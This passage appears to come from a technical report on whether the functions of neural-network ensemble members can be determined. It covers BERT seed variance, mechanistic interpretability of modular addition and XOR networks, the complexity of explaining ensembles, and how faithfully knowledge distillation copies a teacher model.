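The best-known demonstration with language is by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained 100 copies of it to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights. Only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer varied.

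The 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 ordinary test examples. On average, two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which arguably had incorrect labels.

McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test called HANS, which contains sentence pairs for which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works in the training data, but it fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

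| Examples | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last three rows contain only examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, and guessing would get half of them right. The networks therefore relied on the shortcut to very different degrees, but this barely showed in their ordinary scores.

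The 100 networks were right on an average of only 19% of the swapped sentences. A majority vote is right only when more than half of the networks are, so an ensemble of all 100 would have been right on fewer than 40% of these sentences, however the correct answers were distributed. The best single network was right on 66%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others later found that these networks fall into two groups in separate low-loss regions. One group uses grammar, while the other treats a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. This connects the BERT result with the different functions Fort and colleagues found in image networks.

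McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would vary more if the pre-training were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times. Scores on the ordinary test set ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, while scores on HANS varied widely and depended on the random seeds used in both stages. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07.

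The same copies of BERT also differed in how strongly they associated jobs with men or women. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

These experiments are several years old, and the larger BERT had only 340 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models of 2026. They show that models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly, but not how much current language models vary between training runs.

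### Why different starts can lead to different features

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation of why combining networks that differ only in their random initialisation can improve accuracy. They call it the multi-view hypothesis. A "view" is a feature that is enough to identify a class. For example, a car may be recognisable by its wheels or by its headlights.

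In their thought experiment, 80% of images show several such features and the other 20% lack some of them. Suppose that half of this 20% show only wheels and half show only headlights. Training then proceeds in three steps:

1. The random initial weights happen to respond slightly more to one feature, say wheels, and training strengthens this response fastest.
2. The network soon classifies 90% of the car images correctly, because 80% show both features and 10% show only wheels. These images no longer provide much reason to learn about headlights.
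3. The remaining 10% show only headlights. As *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) explains the hypothesis, these are too few to teach the network a new feature, so it memorises them individually.

The network now fits all its training data, but on new images it misses the cars that show only headlights. Another network may start with a slight bias towards headlights and miss the cars that show only wheels. Each is right on about 90% of new car images, and together they have learnt both features.

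Whether the ensemble benefits depends on how it combines its members' outputs. Suppose a clear car feature adds 1 to a network's score for "car", and a faint trace of another class subtracts 0.1. For a car that shows only headlights, the headlight network gives a score of 1 and the wheel network gives −0.1. The average is 0.45, so the ensemble correctly classifies the image as a car.

With only two classes, a majority vote would not improve accuracy in this example. If the number of members is odd, more than half rely on the same feature, so the vote is right on images that show both features or only that one, which is again 90%. With many classes, the wrong votes may be split among several classes, so the correct class can win with a minority of the votes.

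The theory assumes that each class has more than one sufficient feature, that most examples show several of them, and that examples with a missing feature are too rare to force the network to learn the others. Allen-Zhu and Li support these assumptions with experiments on real images. Ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks recognised pictures of cars in different ways, and different groups of units within such networks mostly responded to different features. These results suggest that many images can be classified in more than one way, but they do not establish that real training follows the three steps.

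The theory also assumes that the features are good. A network that learns wheels and one that learns headlights both use real properties of cars. In the engine example, however, the "low" feature became misleading when the sensor drifted, and in the BERT experiment word overlap was misleading whenever word order mattered. An ensemble that collects more features may also collect misleading ones like these.

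The theory predicts that a real member of an ensemble has probably learnt only some of the useful features, but it does not identify which ones. The groups of units in a trained network also have no labels, such as "wheels", to show which features they detect.

### Knowing that members differ and knowing what each one does

A single input on which two members disagree proves that they compute different functions. But a disagreement rate of 16% does not show which member is wrong, why, or what either will do with a new kind of input.

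Special tests can reveal more. A network that scores near 0% on the swapped sentences is probably relying on word overlap, but a higher score is harder to interpret. The best of the 100 BERT networks was right on 66% of those sentences, but none was right on more than 4% of the passive ones, which depend on the same distinction between who acts and who is acted upon. So even the best network had not learnt the general rule. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different special language tests were mostly only weakly related, so a network that passes one may well fail another.

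They recommend that engineers decide what a particular use requires, test models for it, and keep only those that pass. They warn that averaging all the models with good ordinary test scores will not necessarily work better than choosing one carefully. Engineers can also use this approach to select the members of an ensemble.

Safety engineers can therefore partly answer Kurd and Kelly's objection by checking whether each member depends on a feature they already suspect, such as a low pressure reading. Finding features that nobody has thought to test may require analysing the computation inside each member.

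## How far can the computation inside one member be read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations that turn a network's input into its output. It has produced nearly complete descriptions of some very small networks and partial descriptions of larger ones.

### What a full description would contain

Suppose an engineer claims that hidden unit 7 of an engine-monitoring network measures how late the pressure peak is, and that the network reports a fault whenever this unit exceeds 0.6. The claim predicts the network's output on new inputs, including inputs where the output is wrong. It also predicts that the network will report a fault if the engineer sets unit 7 to 0.9 by hand during a healthy cycle. If the network doesn't, the claim is wrong, even if it matched earlier outputs well.

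*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise requires explanations to be causal and open to refutation. It adds that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, since making crude changes to a model's behaviour may require less detail than guaranteeing its performance. A safety argument that depends on a member's function needs a guarantee, so the description has to cover every input the machine might receive.

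Researchers mostly use four methods:

- **Probing** trains a simple model to predict a property of the input, such as whether the peak is late, from the activity in one layer. Success shows that the layer contains this information, but the network may not use it.
- **Ablation** switches off part of the network and measures how the output changes. A large change shows that the part matters for those inputs. A small change is harder to interpret, because other parts may do the same job.
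- **Circuit analysis** looks for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the rest is switched off. Researchers then try to work out what each component of the circuit computes.
- **Sparse dictionaries** deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A second network learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds the activity of a layer by adding up a few of them at a time. The patterns are often easier to label than single neurons, but a label does not show what later layers do with the pattern.

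According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), studying circuits fills a gap left by studying single features, because much of a model's behaviour comes from components that work together across layers. It also describes work from the 1990s in which Giles, Omlin and others studied networks that read a sentence one item at a time. They grouped the networks' internal activity into a limited number of states and described each network as a machine that moves between them. So researchers could already describe the mechanism of some small networks when Kurd and Kelly raised their objection.

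### How a small network adds

The most completely analysed task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm in small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They found that the networks turn addition into rotation around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm and divide it into three steps:

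1. The network represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The second step multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the others. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks for p = 59 with attention fixed at a constant value. This rules out this kind of multiplication, but the networks still solved the task.

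Zhong and colleagues call the alternative the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. To get from this line to an answer, the network needs absolute values, which its hidden units can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for an answer c is then approximately

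|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the method unreliable when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10.

Several circles with different frequencies can make up for this. One network's three main circles had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the first factor is 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% when three auxiliary circles were added. They describe this use of several circles as ensembling within a single network.

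To check which algorithm this network used, the researchers compared both formulas with its scores for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. A standard transformer behaved more like a Clock, and its scores for the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b. Both networks had perfect accuracy, and changing a network's width or attention strength could be enough to switch it from one type to the other.

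Most of the networks fitted neither description. Both algorithms require the numbers to be arranged in circles, which was the case in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later work.

### One algorithm or several?

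Later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a more general algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the frequencies.

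McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' activity with simple waves fitted to it, the networks remained just as accurate across a wide range of training settings. Transformers needed a more complicated type of wave after the first layer.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few frequencies if its neurons follow such waves exactly. By their formula, when p = 59, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough when p = 5,900. But some simple networks learn about p/2 frequencies. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers, greatly reduces the number of frequencies, and they do not know why.

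In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the internal geometry of hundreds of networks. Within each group of neurons that shared a frequency, the first-layer activity in both supposed types, Clock and Pizza, formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A design that received the two numbers side by side produced a ring-shaped surface instead, but the disc is a flattened version of that surface.

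These results are good evidence that the networks share one general algorithm. The networks still differ in detail, since Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in how the scores depend on the inputs. Two papers from 2026 show how much else can vary.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with 512 hidden neurons trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible ones. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels out. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They also prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the random initial weights determine each neuron's frequency, because a frequency that starts out stronger and better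 aligned grows faster than the others. An engineer who has analysed one such network therefore knows what to look for in the next, but still has to measure every neuron in it.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule, the method for calculating and applying weight changes. Every rule that led to good generalisation on modular addition produced the same periodic algorithm, but the effective number of first-hidden-layer neurons that ran it ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Networks that used more neurons were more robust to having some deleted, while those that used fewer learnt subtraction about twice as fast afterwards. Two ensemble members with the same algorithm can therefore differ greatly in how robust they are to damage.

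Sager and colleagues also fitted a periodic formula to the networks' scores. Used by itself, the formula was right on every pair of numbers kept out of training. The networks that spread the work most evenly were right on only 97.6% of these pairs on average, so the formula cannot explain their mistakes. A safety engineer who relied on it would understand the algorithm but would not know where the network fails.

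### How much recurs in language models

If separately trained networks contained the same parts, an engineer could analyse one member of an ensemble and reuse most of the work for the others. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared parts in five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each trained from a different random start. They ran all five on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and searched for neurons in different versions that were consistently active on the same inputs.

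Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such counterparts. In a network with 10,000 neurons, an engineer could reuse the descriptions of 100 to 500 neurons and would have to study the other 9,500 or more from scratch. The shared neurons were also easier to describe, since most had a clear interpretation. Some made the model more or less certain about the next word.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons shared across five GPT-2 models during training. These neurons appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of them were still shared at the next stage checked. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

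The five models may still use the same mechanisms despite the low percentage, because two networks can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. In the modular-addition networks, the same algorithm recurs even though each neuron's role depends on the random start. But researchers knew what correct addition looks like and could search for periodic patterns. Without such a guide, they have to start the analysis of each new member from its own neurons.

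### Many explanations for one network

Even a single network may have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". An explanation of the network has to state which steps it carries out and which neurons carry them out. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

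- They switched off everything outside a circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Of all the circuits, 85 did so perfectly. On average, each had about 536 different interpretations as a series of logical steps that matched the activity of its neurons.
- They started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to the steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change inside the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

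A network with six hidden neurons had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

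Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not check all of its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The totals partly reflect a strict definition. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know what function the network computes. That function is XOR under every explanation, but the explanations can imply different results if a neuron fails, since one may depend on a neuron that another leaves out.

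Méloux and colleagues discuss several possible replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one. A third is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify anything it leaves out. They also accept that the problem may not occur in large models, but argue that someone would need to show why it disappears.

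*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) blames the same lack of uniqueness for many failures in interpretability research. It proposes treating the search for an explanation as a statistical problem, in which researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence and identify further tests that would rule some out.

### Circuits in larger networks

Researchers can't check every circuit in a large network, so they use approximate methods that start from a set of example inputs. Changing a few examples can substantially change the resulting circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a degree of stability. It runs an existing search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that nearly every run selects.

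If the method deletes each example with probability d and keeps components that more than a fraction τ of the runs would select, the result cannot change when someone adds, removes or replaces up to

log(1.5 − τ)/log d

examples, rounded down. In the main image experiments, d was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger sets of examples, it covered as many as 59 changes. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

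Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, and on the smallest version of GPT-2. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Accuracy of the whole network | Accuracy of the stable circuits | Share of the network in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 100 classes of ordinary photographs | 78% | 95% | 34% |
| Recognising unusually difficult photographs | 7% | 94% | 34% |
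| Working out who receives something in a sentence | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Completing a range with a later year | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The circuits were smaller than those found by the ordinary search and at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only the choice of examples, not whether a circuit matches the whole network on new inputs. On the difficult photographs (second row of the table), the circuits were right 94% of the time and the network only 7%, so the circuits are a poor guide to what the network does there.

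How the researchers scored the image circuits probably explains part of this gap. They tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. High accuracy on this test shows that the circuit is enough to recognise the class, but not that it can tell the class apart from others.

The language results are more convincing because the whole network was also right on nearly all of those examples, but the results cover only a few narrow behaviours of a small model from 2019. Anani and colleagues expect the method to work on larger language models but have not tested this. They also warn that a stable circuit may contain only part of the computation behind a model's behaviour.

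In 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan showed how a related method can prove that a given circuit still matches its network when the input changes slightly, according to Anani and colleagues. This guarantee is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but the proofs are so demanding that the method works only for small networks and simple image datasets.

Stability also depends on choices other than the examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers the use of circuits in statements to regulators. It varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and concludes that the evidence from circuits is not robust to these changes. It builds on work by Miller and others, who found that seemingly unimportant details of the method strongly affect how well a circuit appears to match its network.

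### Does the objection still hold?

Kurd and Kelly wrote in 2003 that there was no way to determine the function of each member of an ensemble. Researchers can now describe the mechanism down to single neurons for small networks on simple mathematical tasks, which is the kind of analysis Kurd and Kelly wanted.

However, for most of these tasks, we can find the function a network computes without understanding its mechanism. For p = 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can run a network on all of them in moments. It can also quickly run a network with twenty on-or-off inputs on every possible combination. The complete list of outputs gives the exact function, including every mistake, whichever explanation of the mechanism is right.

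Reading the mechanism would be most valuable for networks with too many possible inputs to list, such as those that process photographs, text or continuous sensor readings. Researchers can show that certain components of these networks are enough to produce a particular behaviour on a sample of inputs, but they cannot yet use a description of those components to derive the output for every input. The objection therefore still holds for most networks that engineers would want to use.

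A member's function could be established without a unique explanation, because any description would be enough if someone proved that it matches the network on every relevant input. A description tested only on a sample might be wrong on other inputs, just as the test score might not hold for them.

Partial descriptions can still help an engineer choose the members of an ensemble. If an analysis suggests that two engine-monitoring networks both depend on the height of the pressure peak, a drifting sensor could make both fail at once. The engineer can test this by lowering the pressure readings, and replace one of the networks if they fail together.

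## Can the combined model be explained, or replaced by one that can?

An engineer who cannot describe every member of an ensemble may still be able to explain the ensemble's individual answers, or replace the ensemble with a model that is easier to explain. Combining simple models by vote can make their answers much harder to explain, but this is not true of neural networks, because a single network is already hard to explain.

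### Explaining one answer

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, judge a model by how quickly a computer can explain its answers. They consider models with yes-or-no features and several kinds of explanation for the answer to one input:

- A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the answer. As long as these features keep their values, the answer stays the same whatever values the others take.
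- A minimal change is the smallest set of features that someone would have to alter to get a different answer.
- A completion count is the share of inputs that give the same answer when some features keep their values and the rest vary freely.
- Shapley values divide the credit for an answer among the features, according to how much the expected answer changes as each feature becomes known.

Suppose a model reports an engine fault if the pressure peak is late and either the peak is low or the temperature is high. In one engine cycle, the peak is late and low, and the temperature is normal. "Late and low" is a sufficient reason for reporting a fault. The minimal change alters only one feature, since the model would not report a fault if the peak were either on time or of normal height.

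### Eleven simple members with 462 reasons

Suppose an ensemble has eleven members. Each reads a different yes-or-no feature and votes yes if that feature is present. One input has all eleven features, so every member votes yes.

Any six of these features guarantee the result, because six votes are a majority. Five are not enough, since the other six members could all vote no. The number of minimal sufficient reasons is therefore

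C(11,6) = 462

Although every member is transparent, the answer has 462 equally good reasons, each containing six of the 11 features. Each feature appears in 252 of these reasons. An engineer who receives only one reason learns nothing about the other five features, which had just as much influence.

Other kinds of explanation avoid this arbitrary choice. If each feature is independently present half the time, all eleven have the same Shapley value, 1/22. Counting completions shows that five features nearly settle the answer when they are present. If the other six vary freely, the vote is yes on 63 of 64 combinations.

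Finding a sufficient reason is easy here, because any six features are enough. The whole function also fits into one short sentence: the ensemble answers yes if at least six of the eleven features are present. So having many sufficient reasons does not make a model hard to understand or a reason hard to find.

### Why voting can make explanations hard to compute

In general, finding or checking a reason can be much harder. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem, and Bassan and colleagues use these classes:

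- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. An example is whether altering at most three features can change the answer. Someone who names the features and their new values can prove it with a single run of the model.
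- **coNP** contains questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a no. An example is whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, which one counterexample can refute.
- **Σ₂ᴾ** also contains questions with an additional layer, such as whether a sufficient reason with at most six features exists. Even after someone proposes six features, checking them is a coNP problem.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many inputs give the same answer.

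A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve the complete problems of the last four classes.

The results cover decision trees, neural networks and linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

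| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of trees or linear models | One neural network or an ensemble of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal change | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
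| Calculate Shapley values | P | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

A small example shows how voting creates the difficulty. Suppose an ensemble has one member for each of k conditions, and that member votes yes when its condition holds. Each condition mentions three features, such as "A and B, but not C". Another k − 1 members always vote yes. A majority of the 2k − 1 members is k votes, so the ensemble answers yes exactly when at least one condition holds.

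Checking whether the ensemble answers yes on every input means checking whether the conditions together cover every combination of features, which is a coNP-complete problem. With 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ combinations. Making the members smaller would not help, because each is already tiny and easy to understand. Bassan and colleagues also use translations from logical formulas in their proofs, and they find that all five tasks remain hard when the members have a fixed maximum size.

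### Two linear models or a few trees

Using fewer members does not help much if the members are linear models. Suppose each feature records whether a certain crate is on a vehicle, and the ensemble has two members. One votes yes if the crates on the vehicle weigh more than 100 kilograms in total, and the other votes yes if they weigh less than 100. Bassan and colleagues count a tie as a yes, so the ensemble answers no only if the total is exactly 100.

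If the crates weigh 14, 23, 31, 45 and 58 kilograms, no combination weighs exactly 100, and the ensemble always answers yes. Checking this takes at most 32 sums. With 60 crates, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and no known method is fast for every possible set of weights.

Checking a sufficient reason or finding a minimal change is therefore hard even for an ensemble of two linear models. The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard uses five linear models. Counting completions and calculating Shapley values are already hard for one.

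This difficulty partly depends on the weights having many digits. If the crates have small whole-number weights, a computer can list every total they can reach, adding one crate at a time, and check whether 100 is among them. For the same reason, counting completions becomes easy for a single linear model with small weights. Counting remains hard for ensembles whose number of linear members can grow.

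A small number of decision trees is much easier to analyse. Every input ends at one leaf of each tree, so a computer can go through every combination of one leaf per tree. To check a sufficient reason, it skips combinations whose leaves contradict each other or the fixed features, and looks for a remaining one that reverses the vote. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but ten such trees have 10²⁰.

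For any fixed number of trees, every task in the table takes time polynomial in the trees' size, except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. A computer can still quickly find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features. Bassan and colleagues conclude that an engineer who wants explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

### Neural networks are already hard to explain

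Combining neural networks does not move any of these tasks into a harder complexity class. An engineer can turn any ensemble into one larger network by placing the members side by side and adding units that count their votes. The larger network gives the same output as the ensemble for every input and takes only polynomial time to build. A method for explaining single networks would therefore also work on ensembles.

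Bassan and colleagues prove this for every kind of explanation whose difficulty class such a conversion leaves unchanged, including many beyond those in the table. Decision trees and linear models behave differently because, if P and NP are different, as most experts believe, no polynomial-time method can turn every ensemble of them into a single model of the same kind.

All five tasks are already hard for one network, so the difficulty of explaining an ensemble of neural networks comes from its members. An engineer who replaces the ensemble with a single network does not move to an easier class of problem.

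The larger network can still take much longer to explain. Suppose the number of steps needed to check a sufficient reason doubled with every ten hidden units. Checking one for a network with 100 hidden units would take 2¹⁰ steps, or about 1,000. Five such networks combined have 500 hidden units, so the check would take 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. The first check might be feasible and the second not, even though both tasks belong to the same complexity class.

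All these results describe the worst case, so they do not determine how often a real ensemble is hard to explain. A hard problem has no known method that is fast on every example, but many examples may be easy, like the one with eleven members. Earlier researchers have explained some tree ensembles by translating them into logical formulas and running solvers, programs that search for solutions efficiently in many practical cases.

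It also does not measure human understanding, as Bassan and colleagues point out. A computer might quickly find a sufficient reason of 400 pixels that means nothing to a person. A sufficient reason is also defined over every combination of feature values, including ones no engine could produce, so it may include features that only rule out impossible inputs.

A sufficient reason is still stronger evidence than a test result. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, a reason with six features proves that the model gives the same answer on all 16,384 inputs that share those six values. But it does not show that the answer is right, and it does not cover the other million or so inputs, which need separate reasons.

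### Copying an ensemble into one network

Another approach is to replace the ensemble. Researchers first did this to save computing power, because every member has to process every input. In 2006, Buciluă and others trained a single network to copy an ensemble. According to *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021), the copy performed about as well as the original on eight two-class problems and was a thousand times smaller and faster.

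*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed this into the method now known as distillation. The original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the classes, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. In the paper's example, a good model is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but even less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

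These small probabilities have little effect on ordinary training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them. If the network's final score for class i is z_i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

where T is a number called the temperature, usually 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 3 and 0, the results are:

| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
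|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 20.2% | 9.5% |

The student learns to match the ensemble's averaged probabilities at a high temperature, then uses a temperature of 1 after training. Hinton and colleagues found that also training the student on the correct answers, with a lower weight, usually helps.

One test used ten speech-recognition networks that started from different random weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, the ensemble 61.1%, and a student network trained to imitate the ensemble 60.8%. The student kept 1.9 of the 2.2 points the ensemble had gained over the single network.

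The teacher's probabilities can even give the student information about classes missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues used a single large network to teach a student to recognise handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3". It had apparently learnt what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

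Hinton and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which Kurd and Kelly call its function. If distillation copied this mapping exactly, an engineer could study the student and apply the findings to the ensemble.

### How closely students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student and the teacher choose the same class. In most of their experiments, the student had the same design as the teacher or, when the teacher was an ensemble, as one of its members.

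| Task | Teacher | Agreement with the student |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One small network, trained on 200 images | More than 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Ensemble of five | 86% at best |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | One network | 86.5% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Ensemble of five | 90.8% |

On ImageNet, agreement was between 80% and 90%. Larger ensembles were easier to copy, possibly because averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely classes. But on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy hardly improved once the teacher had more than four members, although the teacher's accuracy kept rising.

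Similar scores can hide these differences. The ensemble was right on 82.2% of the film reviews and the student on 81.2%, but they gave different answers to 9.2% of them. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model was right each time they disagreed. This was the ensemble on about 5.1% of all reviews and the student on about 4.1%.

Two accurate models agree on many inputs even when neither was trained to copy the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students to copy an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

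Making the student deeper raised its agreement with the teacher by at most two or three percentage points, and in one comparison improved only its accuracy, so the problem was not that the students were too small. Using more training images helped a little, but also made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images.

The main cause seems to be that training does not find the right weights, even when they exist. In one experiment, the student had the same design as a single teacher, so the teacher's weights would have been a perfect solution. The two agreed on only 79% of the training images after an ordinary amount of training, and on 83% after almost 17 times as much. Agreement approached 100% only when the researchers started the student from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights. Starting the student this way doesn't help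 with an ensemble, whose members have different weights.

A student can also lose information about how much the members disagree. If two members both give a fault a probability of 50%, their average is the same as if one gave 0% and the other 100%. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a student trained only on the average loses the information about uncertainty contained in the members' differences. Some methods therefore train the student to predict a distribution of possible probabilities.

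### Students that copy mistakes

Later studies disagree about whether a closer copy is a better model. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, but students with higher agreement tended to gain more accuracy from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' answers more similar to their teachers', but this similarity was only weakly related to how well the students performed.

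Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to separate copying from other effects of distillation. Their teachers were single networks, not ensembles. They compared each student with two kinds of control. One was a network trained normally from the same initial weights but with the examples in a different order. The other was trained like the student, but with a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability.

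These are average results for the students of one teacher per task, with the greatest weight on the teacher's output:

| Task | Student disagrees with teacher | Closest control disagrees with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Small photographs in 200 classes | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| The same, with a teacher trained on altered images | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| Spoken commands | 11.4% | 12.5% |
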